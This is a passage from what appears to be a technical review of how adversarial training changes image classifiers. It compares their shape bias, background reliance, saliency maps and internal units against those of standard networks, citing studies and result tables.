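| ResNet50 | Standard | 17.4% | 33.7% | 39.0% |
| ResNet50 | ℓ2 | 44.0% | 26.2% | 40.3% |
| ResNet50 | ℓ∞ | 43.1% | 30.7% | 38.5% |
| Wide ResNet50 | Standard | 18.3% | 34.9% | 40.6% |
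| Wide ResNet50 | ℓ2 | 43.3% | 28.4% | 41.0% |
| Wide ResNet50 | ℓ∞ | 44.9% | 30.9% | 38.1% |
| XCiT-S12 | Standard | 25.6% | 69.8% | 46.7% |
| XCiT-S12 | ℓ∞ | 46.8% | 37.0% | 39.8% |

Adversarial training more than doubled the share of shape answers in every ResNet, and the two norms had almost the same effect. The ℓ2 ResNet50 chose the shape class for 44% of the images, while people chose it for 77.6%. Texture answers make up at most the other 56% of the model's answers, so its shape bias is at least 44%.

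### High and low frequencies

Any image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry broad areas of light, dark and colour, and high-frequency waves carry fine texture and sharp edges. A high-pass filter keeps only the fine detail, while a low-pass filter removes it and leaves a blurred picture.

All the robust models in the table did worse than their standard versions on high-frequency images. The ℓ∞ ResNets lost 2 to 5 points less than the ℓ2 ones. On low-frequency images, the ℓ∞ models were 2 to 3 points behind the ℓ2 models in the two larger networks and level with them in ResNet18. One would expect this pattern if ℓ2 training favours cues that a network can average over a large area, but the differences are small.

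Zhang and Zhu found a far larger effect. On Caltech-256, accuracy on high-frequency images fell from 16.5% for the standard model to 3.6% for an ℓ∞ model, while accuracy on low-frequency images rose from 15.8% to 71.1%. Gavrikov and colleagues found no such gain for any ℓ∞ model, but they averaged over several filter strengths, whereas Zhang and Zhu give a single figure for a filter with a sharp cut-off. The training data also differed. The two studies agree that robust models make less use of fine detail. Whether these models also recognise blurred pictures better seems to depend on how the pictures are blurred.

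One explanation, from Gavrikov and colleagues, is that a network attacked during training learns to ignore local, high-frequency patterns, because attacks on standard networks can work by slightly altering them. It relies instead on low frequencies, which carry global structure such as shape. Low frequencies are also generally much stronger than high ones in photographs, so an attack with a fixed budget changes them proportionally less.

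Using low frequencies is not the same as using shape. The robust ResNet50 with ℓ2 training recognised more black silhouettes than the standard one (60.6% against 48.1%), but hardly more line drawings of the same objects (25.6% against 23.8%). A silhouette is a large dark area and a line drawing consists of thin edges, so robust networks may be responding to large areas of strong contrast more than to outlines, though each set has only 160 images. They also did very badly when the contrast was low, with accuracy falling from 83.6% to 32.1%. This would be expected if they have learned to ignore small differences, because lowering the contrast makes every difference in the image smaller.

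### Why shape bias does not measure background reliance

The cue-conflict images contain no scenes, such as sea, sky or meadow. The objects came from photographs with white backgrounds, and style transfer then spread the texture over the whole picture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the test because this gives the texture class more of the image than the shape class. The lack of scenes is a greater problem for studying backgrounds, because a model that depended heavily on scenes in ordinary photographs could still have a high shape bias.

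The backgrounds of these images contain a texture cue, and robust models follow it less, but this is evidence only about background texture. A classifier can also use other properties of a background, above all its colour and layout, such as a band of blue beneath a band of grey.

Those properties should survive adversarial training better than texture does. Suppose the sea behind a ship is 0.3 bluer on average than a meadow, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its ripples make neighbouring pixels differ by 0.03. An attacker limited to an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can shift each value by up to 0.031. This shift can flatten the ripples but moves the water's colour only about a tenth of the way towards the meadow's. Adversarial training would then teach the network to ignore the ripples, but the network could still use the blue. Its shape bias would rise, while its reliance on the background could stay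 the same or grow. This is a hypothesis, and none of the texture and shape tests on robust models was designed to check it.

The public ResNets provide indirect evidence that background reliance can vary without a matching change in shape bias. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ models predict the shape class about equally often, but on ImageNet-9 the ℓ2 models exceeded the standard models' Background Gap much more often than the ℓ∞ models did. If shape bias determined how much a model used the background, the two groups should have exceeded that gap about equally often.

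More direct evidence comes from networks without adversarial training. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested networks on IllusionBench, a set of images in which the contents of a scene, such as a forest or a market, form the shape of something else, such as a cat or a guitar. A ResNet50 trained on restyled images is among the most shape-biased networks in the cue-conflict test; Geirhos and colleagues measured a shape bias of 81% for theirs. On IllusionBench, however, such a network named the hidden shape in only 14.3% of images, compared with 8.7% for a standard ResNet50, and its internal representation grouped the images mainly by scene.

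Lu and colleagues did better with a training schedule modelled on infant vision, in which images start out blurred, low-contrast and colourless and gradually become clearer. Their most shape-biased network reached a shape recall of 36.2% and a scene recall of 20.1%, compared with a scene recall of around 60% for other models. They also trained ResNets adversarially, with budgets of up to 4/255, and report that this did not produce the same ability to recognise hidden shapes. The benchmark cannot fully separate scene from texture, since a forest is recognisable by its leaves as well as its layout. But it does show that a network can score high on the cue-conflict test and still have a strong tendency to classify by scene.

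### Fine detail on the object

If adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small patterns, it may also make it less sensitive to useful details of the object, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* tested this idea by combining the two experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. The researchers trained a network on invisibly altered, relabelled images, then tested it on images rebuilt from a robust network's features. If non-robust features were unrelated to robust ones, accuracy would be at chance. Accuracy was 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 24% to 31% on a nine-class subset of ImageNet, where chance is 11%. (This subset has different classes from the ImageNet-9 of the background experiments.) When the new labels followed a fixed rule, which penalises reliance on visible content, accuracy fell to between 11% and 14% on CIFAR-10 and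 between 22% and 25% on the ImageNet subset.

Some non-robust features therefore respond to pieces of the patterns that robust features respond to. The experiment does not show whether those pieces belong to the object or the background. A robust network also uses backgrounds, so the rebuilt images may contain water or grass, and a small pattern in them could be part of a ripple or a whisker.

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, measured the loss of sensitivity more directly. They used BigGAN, a network that generates images, and changed the activity of its layers until a classifier gave a chosen wrong answer. Changes to the early layers alter coarse properties such as the shape of a building, and changes to the late layers alter fine ones such as the texture of a brick. Five human judges voted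 on whether the picture still showed its original class. The table gives the average size of the change needed, so a higher number means a more robust classifier. The numbers are comparable only within a column:

| Classifier | First six layers (coarse) | Middle six layers | Last six layers (fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| Robust ResNet50, ℓ2 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| Robust ResNet50, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

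Adversarial training made these networks more robust to fine changes but more sensitive to coarse ones. Fooling the robust models took fine changes 14 to 19 times as large as those needed to fool standard models, but coarse changes only about a third as large. (The paper gives the ℓ2 budget as 0.3, but the model's clean accuracy of 57.9% suggests that it was about 3.)

Coarse changes can affect the object, the background or both. For example, to make a classifier call a volcano a goldfish, the method darkened the sky, added erupting lava and put rocks in the foreground. Dunn and colleagues suggest that robust models rely on fragile correlations among coarse features, and mention background colour as a cue that would remain useful during adversarial training. They did not test this separately, so their result is compatible with more reliance on the background but does not establish it.

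The loss of fine detail could also lower a model's relative foreground sensitivity without making the model use the background more. Backgrounds are often out of focus, so a network that ignores fine detail would lose more evidence from the object than from its surroundings. Nobody appears to have tested this either.

### Newer tests that remove one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues argue that standard convolutional networks never had a strong texture bias. They remove one cue and measure how much accuracy remains, instead of setting two cues against each other. A standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, 83% when they shuffled nine large squares of the image, and only 28% when they shuffled 36 smaller ones. They conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, such as the contours of parts. They also point out that the "textures" in the cue-conflict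 images contain pieces of contour.

This changes how to interpret the robust models' results more than it changes the results themselves, since the same tests were used on standard and robust networks. A drop in texture answers may partly be a drop in the use of small object parts. The case against texture bias is not conclusive, though, because the researchers measured a nearly identical smoothing filter and found that it left about half of the fine detail in place.

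Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, remove texture more thoroughly, with a process that spreads colour along edges but hardly across them. To remove shape, they divide the picture into 32 irregular cells and fill each with a random piece of the same picture. If Q_S is a model's accuracy on the images without texture and Q_T its accuracy on the shuffled ones, their score is

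$$S_{cd} = \frac{Q_S/s}{Q_S/s + Q_T/t}$$

where s and t are the averages of Q_S and Q_T over all the models tested. A score above 0.5 therefore means that a model leans more towards shape than the group does on average, and the same model could score differently in another group.

The scores correlate strongly with cue-conflict shape bias across 43 classifiers, but a model can count as shape-biased on one measure and texture-biased on the other. ConvNeXt-L, for example, scores 0.56 here and 0.35 in the cue-conflict test. The raw accuracies also differ sharply from those of Burgert and colleagues. A ResNet101 got 33% on images without texture and 85% on shuffled ones, nearly the reverse of the ResNet50's pattern, although the shuffled pieces are about 40 pixels across in both studies. The studies differ in their networks, their scoring rules and the amount of texture they remove, and whether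 a network is found to "use texture" evidently depends a good deal on such choices.

### Object texture and background texture

Both of the newer methods alter the whole image, and Burgert and colleagues list no adversarially trained networks. None of the tests in this section separates background texture from object texture in a robust model. The object outlines in RIVAL10 would make such a test fairly easy, since researchers could smooth away texture only inside or only outside them.

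The closest evidence comes from ObjectCompose, in which Malik and colleagues painted new backgrounds around unchanged objects. Textured backgrounds lowered the standard ResNet50's accuracy by 2.7 percentage points more than coloured ones did. With adversarial training, this difference shrank to 1.1 points at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255 and then reversed. At 8/255, coloured backgrounds lowered accuracy by 3.9 points more than textured ones. This pattern would be expected if adversarial training made networks less sensitive to background texture but not to background colour. It is only weak evidence, because the textured backgrounds also varied in colour and each accuracy was measured on just 1,000 images.

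## Saliency maps and input gradients

Adding noise or replacing the background changes the image, so a network may respond partly to the change itself. A saliency map avoids this problem by scoring how much each region of an unaltered image influenced the output. The maps of robust models often trace the object closely, which seems to contradict the noise experiments, but much of the disagreement probably comes from what the maps leave out.

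### How a map becomes a score

The simplest saliency map is the input gradient:

1. Run the image through the network and take the score of the predicted class, before the network converts its scores to probabilities.
2. Compute the derivative of this score with respect to every pixel value.
3. Ignore the signs and display the sizes as brightness.

In a saliency map, a pixel is bright if a tiny change to it would alter the score a lot. An attacker uses almost the same information, but follows the gradient of the loss rather than the score.

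Grad-CAM is coarser. It uses the last convolutional layer, which in a ResNet50 has 2,048 channels, each a grid of 7 × 7 cells for an image of the usual size:

1. Compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell in every channel.
2. Average these derivatives over each channel k to get its weight, α_k.
3. Multiply each channel's values A^k by its weight, add up the channels and set negative totals to zero.
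4. Enlarge the 7 × 7 result to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

Before the enlargement, the value for the cell in row i and column j is

$$M_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

A ResNet computes each class score as a weighted sum of channel averages. Grad-CAM therefore divides the score exactly among the 49 cells, except for a constant and any negative cell totals, which it discards.

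Researchers can compare a map with an outline of the object by keeping only the pixels that score at least 0.5 and computing the intersection over union (IoU). This is the number of pixels in both the kept region and the object, divided by the number in either, so a perfect match scores 1. Suppose a ship covers 10,000 pixels and the kept region covers 12,000, of which 8,000 are on the ship. Together they cover 14,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000/14,000, or 0.57.

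### The clean gradients of robust models

The input gradient of a standard model usually looks like scattered speckle, while that of a robust model tends to follow the outlines of the object. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) credits early reports of this to 2019 papers by Tsipras, Kim and their colleagues. Also in 2019, Zhang and Zhu found that the saliency maps of robust networks were sparser and concentrated more on shapes and contours.

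Adversarial training can make saliency maps cleaner partly because it reduces the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small budget ε, the most an attacker can raise the loss is roughly ε times the dual norm of this gradient, so training for robustness pushes the gradient down. Responding to pixels that don't help with classification only makes the network easier to attack, and training should remove that response. But the network may keep responding to a patch of water that helps it identify ships. A cleaner map therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network relies less on the background.

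People find the cleaner maps more convincing. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed gradient maps of 20 images from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) to 65 graduate students with computer vision experience. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 with maps from standard models and 3.08 with maps from robust ones. Some students described the robust maps as sharper but incomplete, missing structure around the object.

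A test of the maps' accuracy showed much less improvement. Bhusal and colleagues removed the pixels that each map ranked highest and measured how quickly the model's accuracy fell, so maps that identify the important pixels score higher. With adversarial training, the score for plain input gradients rose from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10 and fell from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST. Trust in the robust maps rose by a full point on the same two datasets, so their appearance is a poor guide to how well they explain the model.

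### Do gradients mark the features a model uses?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, found a larger advantage for robust models with a different test:

1. Train a standard or robust network and rank the pixel values of every image by the size of their gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of values in each image and sets the rest to zero, and another that keeps only the bottom k%.
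3. Train a new network on each copy and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

They call the difference DiffROAR. It should be positive if large gradients mark the more informative pixels, and zero on average for a random ranking.

For standard ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on ten broad classes of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever k was below about 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. Robust ResNets had positive scores under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training, and the scores rose with the perturbation budget. In three other convolutional architectures, at k = 20%, standard models scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while ℓ∞-trained models with a budget of 6/255 scored about 15.

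These scores show where the useful information is, but not whether it belongs to the object. Water helps to predict "ship", so a map that highlights it can get a high DiffROAR score. The test also assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original one, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. If the top-ranked pixels trace a hull, their arrangement could reveal the class even without their colours. Replacing the removed pixels with noise instead of zeros gave the same results on CIFAR-10, but noise wouldn't hide the arrangement either.

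Without retraining, the results were less consistent. Robust ResNets still did better than standard ones, but in simpler networks without convolutions, large gradients marked important pixels in both kinds of model.

### A dataset with a known answer

Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST to remove the uncertainty about which features a network uses. Each image has two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square crossed by lines, which is the same for both classes. The digit is on top in a random half of the images.

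Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions, so neither kind of network was using it. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both the square and the digit, while the ℓ2 robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues attribute this to "feature leakage". A standard network has learned that a digit may appear in either block, so it is sensitive to changes in both. The gradient highlights the square because drawing part of a digit over it would change the score, even though the square itself contributes nothing. When they always put the digit in the top block, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

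They also proved a version of this result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In their simplified data, the signal can appear in any block in the first half, and the second half contains only noise. At least one classifier with the largest possible margin has an equally large gradient on every block that could hold the signal, regardless of which one does. In an experiment with ten blocks of one number each, a standard network's gradient was spread evenly over the five possible positions, while an ℓ∞ robust network's gradient highlighted the correct one.

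This matters for comparisons of background use. Neither network ever depended on the square, but measuring how much of the gradient fell on it would suggest that the standard network did and that adversarial training removed the dependence. A cleaner map after adversarial training may therefore reflect a change in how accurately the gradient explains the network, with no change in which region the network relies on.

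The square in BlockMNIST carries no information about the class, so the dataset can't show what happens with real backgrounds, which can be informative. The researchers varied the digits and the number of classes, but never made the square informative. A version in which the square's pattern matched the digit in, say, 95% of training images would be closer to Waterbirds, and would show whether a robust network's gradient is still small on the square when the square helps predict the class.

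### Similar Grad-CAM overlap, different sensitivity to noise

The outlines in RIVAL10 allow a direct comparison between saliency and noise sensitivity. Moayeri and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for the models in their noise test and measured their IoU with the objects. Average overlap was similar across the groups of models, and the maps of robust ResNets matched the objects well even though these networks had low relative foreground sensitivity (RFS).

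The threshold in the IoU calculation can hide how much saliency lies outside the object. If a ship fills a fifth of the image, and a map gives it a score of 1 and everything else 0.4, the IoU is a perfect 1 even though 62% of the total saliency is outside the ship. But Moayeri and colleagues also used four other measures, including the share of total saliency that lies on the object, and none of them separated the models consistently. The threshold is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement with RFS.

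A more likely reason is that Grad-CAM locates evidence in the last layer's grid, not in the original pixels. In a ResNet50, each cell of that grid can depend on a very large part of the image. A cell over the ship's hull may respond to "hull surrounded by water", and Grad-CAM then attributes the whole response to the ship. If a robust model combines object and context this way more than a standard model does, its RFS could fall while its Grad-CAM map stays on the object.

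The noise test could also be the misleading one, because noise on the water, like grey fill, might disturb cells over the ship even if the network doesn't use water. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could replace the water with ordinary water from another photograph, then with a meadow, and record how the cells over the ship change. A larger change with the meadow would suggest that those cells encode the surroundings.

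The maps are still useful for finding individual failures. Moayeri and colleagues sorted images by the difference in average saliency between object and background. The images with the lowest values showed that models used twigs, branches and bird feeders to recognise birds. Overlap varied much more between classes than between models.

### How a gradient can understate the background

Input gradients have a different weakness, which is that they can understate cues spread over many pixels, as background cues often are. Suppose that a network scores "ship" by adding the average blueness of a background of 40,000 pixels to the average redness of a hull of 10,000 pixels. The two cues have equal weight, so raising either average by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1. But the derivative is 1/40,000 for each background pixel and 1/10,000 for each hull pixel. The hull is therefore four times as bright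 in the saliency map, and a map that keeps only pixels above half the maximum shows only the hull. Its IoU with the ship is 1, although the network relies on the background just as much.

Adding up the gradient over each region corrects this error, since both totals are 1, but it doesn't help with a saturated cue. If the network stops responding to blueness once the average exceeds 0.2, and the sea's average is 0.5, the gradient on the water is zero. Replacing the sea with a meadow could still lower the score considerably, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and the noise and background tests make large ones.

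The same problem affects evidence from attacks. In *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) divided adversarial perturbations into groups of pixels that work together. They found more of these groups on the foreground in robust networks than in standard ones, and took this as evidence that robust networks focus mainly on the foreground. But an attacker changes the pixels where a given change does the most damage. In the ship example, the most effective ℓ2 attack would get 80% of its effect from the hull, although the network gives the hull and the water equal weight.

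### Concentration on few pixels

A map can also be sparse, meaning that a small share of the pixels accounts for most of the total. One measure of this is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. If the absolute gradients of an image, sorted from smallest to largest, are v₁ to v_d, then

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{v_k}{\sum_j v_j}\cdot\frac{d-k+\tfrac12}{d}$$

The index is 0 if all the values are equal and close to 1 if only one pixel has a nonzero gradient. In tests by Bhusal and colleagues, ℓ∞ training raised the average index from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ten classes of ImageNet. The ImageNet model was trained with a perturbation budget of only 1/255 and was hardly robust, with 12.2% accuracy under attack, so the small increase is weak evidence of what stronger training would do on large images.

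Lunk and colleagues explain the concentration with the dual norm, which is the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ budget. Training therefore acts on the gradient much as the lasso acts on the weights of a linear model. For networks with one hidden layer, they proved that training selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one that minimises the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient plus a measure of the network's complexity. The result holds in the limit of many training examples, many units and a budget that shrinks to zero. The proof covers a variant of adversarial training that coincides with the usual method only for certain loss functions.

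They also tested ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 and the public ImageNet ResNet50s. In both, a larger ℓ∞ budget reduced the ℓ1 norm of the gradients and increased the share of values below a fixed threshold. The second result could mean only that all the values had shrunk, but Hoyer sparsity, which doesn't depend on overall size, also rose. ℓ2 training did not increase Hoyer sparsity. This difference matters because many measurements of background reliance come from ℓ2 models. The ℓ2 networks in BlockMNIST also show that gradients can highlight the right object even though ℓ2 training doesn't generally make them sparser.

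Duan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Inequality Phenomenon in $l_{\infty}$-Adversarial Training, and Its Unrealized Threats* that a few pixels dominate the predictions of ℓ∞ models, and that this concentration increases with the budget. They could easily fool the models by covering the most important pixels or replacing them with noise. The models had not trained against such changes, which alter a few pixels by far more than the budget allows. Covering five pixels can remove all the evidence for a score that rests on those five, but removes only 1% of the evidence for a score that rests equally on 500.

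A proposed remedy, input gradient distillation, uses a standard network as a teacher. During ℓ∞ training, the robust network also learns to align its input gradient with the teacher's. The measure of alignment is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(g_s, g_t) = \frac{\langle g_s, g_t\rangle}{\|g_s\|_2\,\|g_t\|_2}$$

The robust network can therefore spread its gradient over as many pixels as the teacher does while keeping it small enough to resist attacks. Compared with ordinary ℓ∞ training, the method reduced error rates by up to 60% when noise was added to the most important pixels and by up to 16% when those pixels were covered, and the networks kept their adversarial robustness. However, the method probably makes their saliency maps harder to interpret, since a standard teacher's gradients can highlight regions that the teacher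 doesn't use.

### Few pixels are not the same as the object

Neither sparsity nor fragility to occlusion shows where the important pixels are. The following made-up maps cover an image of 100 pixels, of which 20 belong to the object:

| Where the saliency lies | Gini index | Share on the object | IoU with the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the whole image | 0 | 20% | 0.20 |
| Evenly over the object | 0.80 | 100% | 1.00 |
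| On four pixels of the object | 0.96 | 100% | 0.20 |
| On four pixels of the background | 0.96 | 0% | 0 |

The last two maps are equally sparse, but one is entirely on the object and the other entirely off it. IoU depends on location, but also on how much of the image a map covers. It gives a map on four object pixels the same score as a map that covers the whole image, so it could fail to show a real shift towards the object in an ℓ∞ model.

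The noise experiments are weak, indirect evidence of where the few dominant pixels are. If these pixels were mostly on the object, noise there should reduce the accuracy of ℓ∞ models especially sharply and raise their RFS, but in the 20-model follow-up, ℓ∞ training lowered RFS. Some of the dominant pixels may therefore be in the background, although RFS also depends on how well the remaining object features withstand noise.

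A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares saliency inside and outside object outlines for standard and robust models. The outlines in RIVAL10 and the public ResNets would be enough to run such a study. It would need to report each region's sparsity and share of the total gradient, then check the result by replacing the background. This check is needed because feature leakage can make a standard model seem to use the background more than it does, and saturation can hide a robust model's use of it.

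## What individual units and whole representations encode

Saliency maps trace a network's output back to the pixels. Researchers can also examine what units inside the network respond to. If adversarial training makes a classifier depend more on the background, a robust network might have more units for sky, grass or water, or it might give such units more weight. The studies of individual units date from 2020 to 2022, and those of whole layers from 2025 and 2026. None of them directly compares object and background features in standard and robust networks.

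### Labelling channels with Network Dissection

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives each channel of a convolutional layer a label that people can understand. It uses images in which people have marked about 1,400 concepts in six categories: objects, parts, scenes, textures, colours and materials. The procedure for each channel is:

1. Run the images through the network and record where the channel is strongly active.
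2. Compare this area with the marked area of every concept and compute the IoU, the overlap measure also used for saliency maps.
3. Label the channel with the concept that has the highest IoU.

A channel whose active area best matches the outlines of dogs therefore counts as a dog detector.

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, applied this method to AlexNet, GoogLeNet (another early convolutional network) and ResNet50. They compared a standard version of each with one trained adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 3. For ResNet50, they describe the changes in detectors without giving percentages:

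| | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias, standard | 26.4% | 25.1% | 22.2% |
| Shape bias, robust | 65.3% | 65.6% | 70.4% |
| Channels labelled | 1,152 | 5,808 | 3,904 |
| Change in colour detectors | +117% | +102% | More |
| Change in texture detectors | +7% | +34% | More |
| Change in object detectors | −28% | −20% | Fewer |
| Share of channels that shifted to colour or texture | About 11% | About 15% | About 10% |

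GoogLeNet also lost 26% of its detectors for parts of objects. The shifts were often larger in later layers. The robust AlexNet had fewer object detectors and more colour detectors mainly in the last two of its five convolutional layers. Chen and colleagues suggest that later layers change more because they are more specific to the task.

A channel labelled as a texture detector can also help a network recognise shapes, which partly explains how the robust networks relied more on shape despite having fewer object detectors and more texture detectors. Chen and colleagues switched off one channel at a time and counted how many correct shape and texture answers changed on the cue-conflict images. One channel in the standard AlexNet was labelled "spiralled" but also responded to clocks and car wheels. Switching it off changed 18 shape answers and 22 texture answers. On average, texture channels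 in the standard AlexNet affected nearly twice as many texture answers as shape answers, while those in the robust AlexNet affected both about equally.

A network can presumably recognise the outline of a ship by combining channels for edges and stripes, even if no single channel matches whole ships. Chen and colleagues found the same combination of strong shape bias and few object detectors in a ResNet50 trained on restyled images, without adversarial training. After further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the network gained object detectors and its bias shifted back to texture. The loss of object detectors may therefore be a general result of training that makes fine texture unreliable.

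The labels also fit the channels only loosely. The "spiralled" channel had an IoU of only 0.057, which means that about 11% of its active area would overlap with the marked area if the two were the same size. The average AlexNet channel reached an IoU of at least 0.01 with 26 concepts in the standard network and 22 in the robust one. A channel's best label therefore leaves out most of what the channel responds to, though robust channels seem to be slightly more selective.

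### More sky detectors and fewer dog detectors

The changes within the object category are more relevant to backgrounds than the totals. Network Dissection counts sky and ceilings as objects, but in most ImageNet photographs they are context. The robust AlexNet had 52 more detectors for these two concepts than the standard one (40 for sky and 12 for ceilings). It had 54 fewer detectors for dogs, cats and people (30 for dogs, 13 for cats and 11 for people), which are often the labelled object.

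This is the closest that Chen and colleagues come to counting object and background channels, and it fits the idea that robust networks encode more of the background. But these concepts had some of the largest changes, so they don't represent the whole category. The counts also don't show how much the classifier relies on each channel.

A sky detector may respond to any large, smooth area rather than to sky in particular. Such a channel could match the outlines of sky and ceilings better than anything else, but it would also respond to the side of a white van, which is part of the object. The first-layer filters of the robust networks were visibly smoother than those of the standard networks. Chen and colleagues measured smoothness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values and is lower for smoother filters. Averaged over the convolutional layers, it fell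 from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet, but rose slightly in ResNet50, from 18 to 20.

Smooth filters can block noise, which matters for the experiments that add noise to one region. In the robust AlexNet, mild noise hardly changed the smoothness of the first layer's output, and the network classified 56% of noisy images correctly, compared with 11% for the standard one. But robust ResNets do not always tolerate noise better. With the same kind of noise, the robust ResNet50 classified 34% of images correctly, compared with 46% for the standard one, although both had classified all of the original images correctly.

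Finally, Chen and colleagues did not compare the robust networks with a standard network of equally low accuracy. The robust AlexNet classified 39.8% of ImageNet test images correctly, and the standard one 56.5%. ImageNet includes about 150 kinds of four-legged animals, so a network that is worse at telling them apart might have fewer dog detectors for that reason alone. An underfitted standard network, like the one Zhang and Zhu used in their texture tests, would have been a useful control.

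### People's judgements of a robust network's units

Salient ImageNet comes closer to the distinction between object and context, because people judged whether each unit responded to the object. Singla and Feizi took the units from the last layer of a single ResNet50, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. This layer has 2,048 units, too many to check for every class, so they ranked the units by their average contribution to the class score:

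$$IV_{i,j} = \bar r_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

r̄_j(i) is the average activity of unit j over the training images that the network assigns to class i, and w_{i,j} is the unit's weight in the score for that class. For each of a class's top five units, workers saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of the active regions, and versions of the images altered to exaggerate whatever the unit responded to. Five workers judged each pair of class and unit by majority vote.

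Singla and Feizi covered 232 classes in this way, and Singla and colleagues added the other 768:

| Classes | Pairs judged | Core | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 232 | 1,160 | 1,000 | 160 |
| Other 768 | 3,840 | 3,372 | 468 |
| All 1,000, as published | 5,000 | 4,370 | 630 |

(The published totals differ by two from the sum of the two studies.) About one pair in eight was spurious. At least one of the five units was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15 classes.

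These are counts of pairs, because the same unit can be core for one class and spurious for another. One unit that seems to respond to mountains is core for the classes "mountain", "valley" and "volcano", but spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot". So it makes little sense to divide a network's units into fixed groups of object units and background units.

The spurious labels are somewhat less reliable than the core ones. Singla and colleagues had workers check whether each unit highlighted the same thing across a larger set of images from its class. The units did so for 96.5% of the core pairs and 86.8% of the spurious pairs.

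Singla and colleagues also examined how these units contribute to the robust network's mistakes, without adding any noise. For each of 324 classes with at least one core and one spurious unit, they compared the images that the network wrongly assigned to the class with those it assigned correctly. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images activated the spurious units more and the core units less, which suggests that the spurious units caused many of the errors. For example, the network labelled a fireboat an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky. In 17 classes, the pattern was reversed, and the spurious units tended to help. For instance, the flame of a match helped the network recognise a matchstick that was mostly outside the picture.

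So this robust network encodes a lot of context and sometimes makes mistakes because of it. But nobody labelled the units of a standard ResNet50 in the same way, so the figures don't show whether adversarial training increased or decreased the number of spurious pairs.

Repeating the study on a standard network would also be difficult. Singla and Feizi chose a robust network because its units are easier for people to interpret. When researchers alter an image to activate a unit of a standard network more strongly, the change often looks like noise or is too small to see. Workers might disagree about such a unit because the image is unclear, regardless of what the unit responds to.

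Standard networks do react to many of the same cues, as the loggerhead images showed. In photographs of drakes (male ducks), adding noise to any of the spurious regions that Singla and Feizi found with the robust network lowered a standard ResNet50's accuracy by more than 40%, while adding noise to any of the core regions lowered it by less than 5%.

Researchers could avoid the problem of interpretation by running the RIVAL10 photographs through both networks and automatically recording how much of each unit's activity falls inside the object's outline. As with Grad-CAM, activity inside the outline could still depend on the object's surroundings, but at least both networks would be measured the same way.

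### More features than units

Labelling single units assumes that each one represents a single thing. Many researchers think that networks instead store features as directions, each spread over many units. A layer can then hold more features than it has units, as long as few features are active at once. This is called superposition. An ImageNet ResNet18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 classes from a last hidden layer with 512 units.

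The cost is that features overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, describe a layer's output h as a sum of feature directions v_i, each multiplied by the feature's activity a_i. If the directions have length 1, reading off feature j gives

$$v_j^{T}h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\, v_j^{T}v_i$$

The first term is the feature's true activity, and the second is interference from other features. Suppose a "ship" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other features. If an ordinary photograph fully activates three of them, the interference is 0.3, which is small enough that the network can learn to ignore it. An attacker who activates all 100 by just 0.1 each produces interference of 1.0, the same signal a ship would produce.

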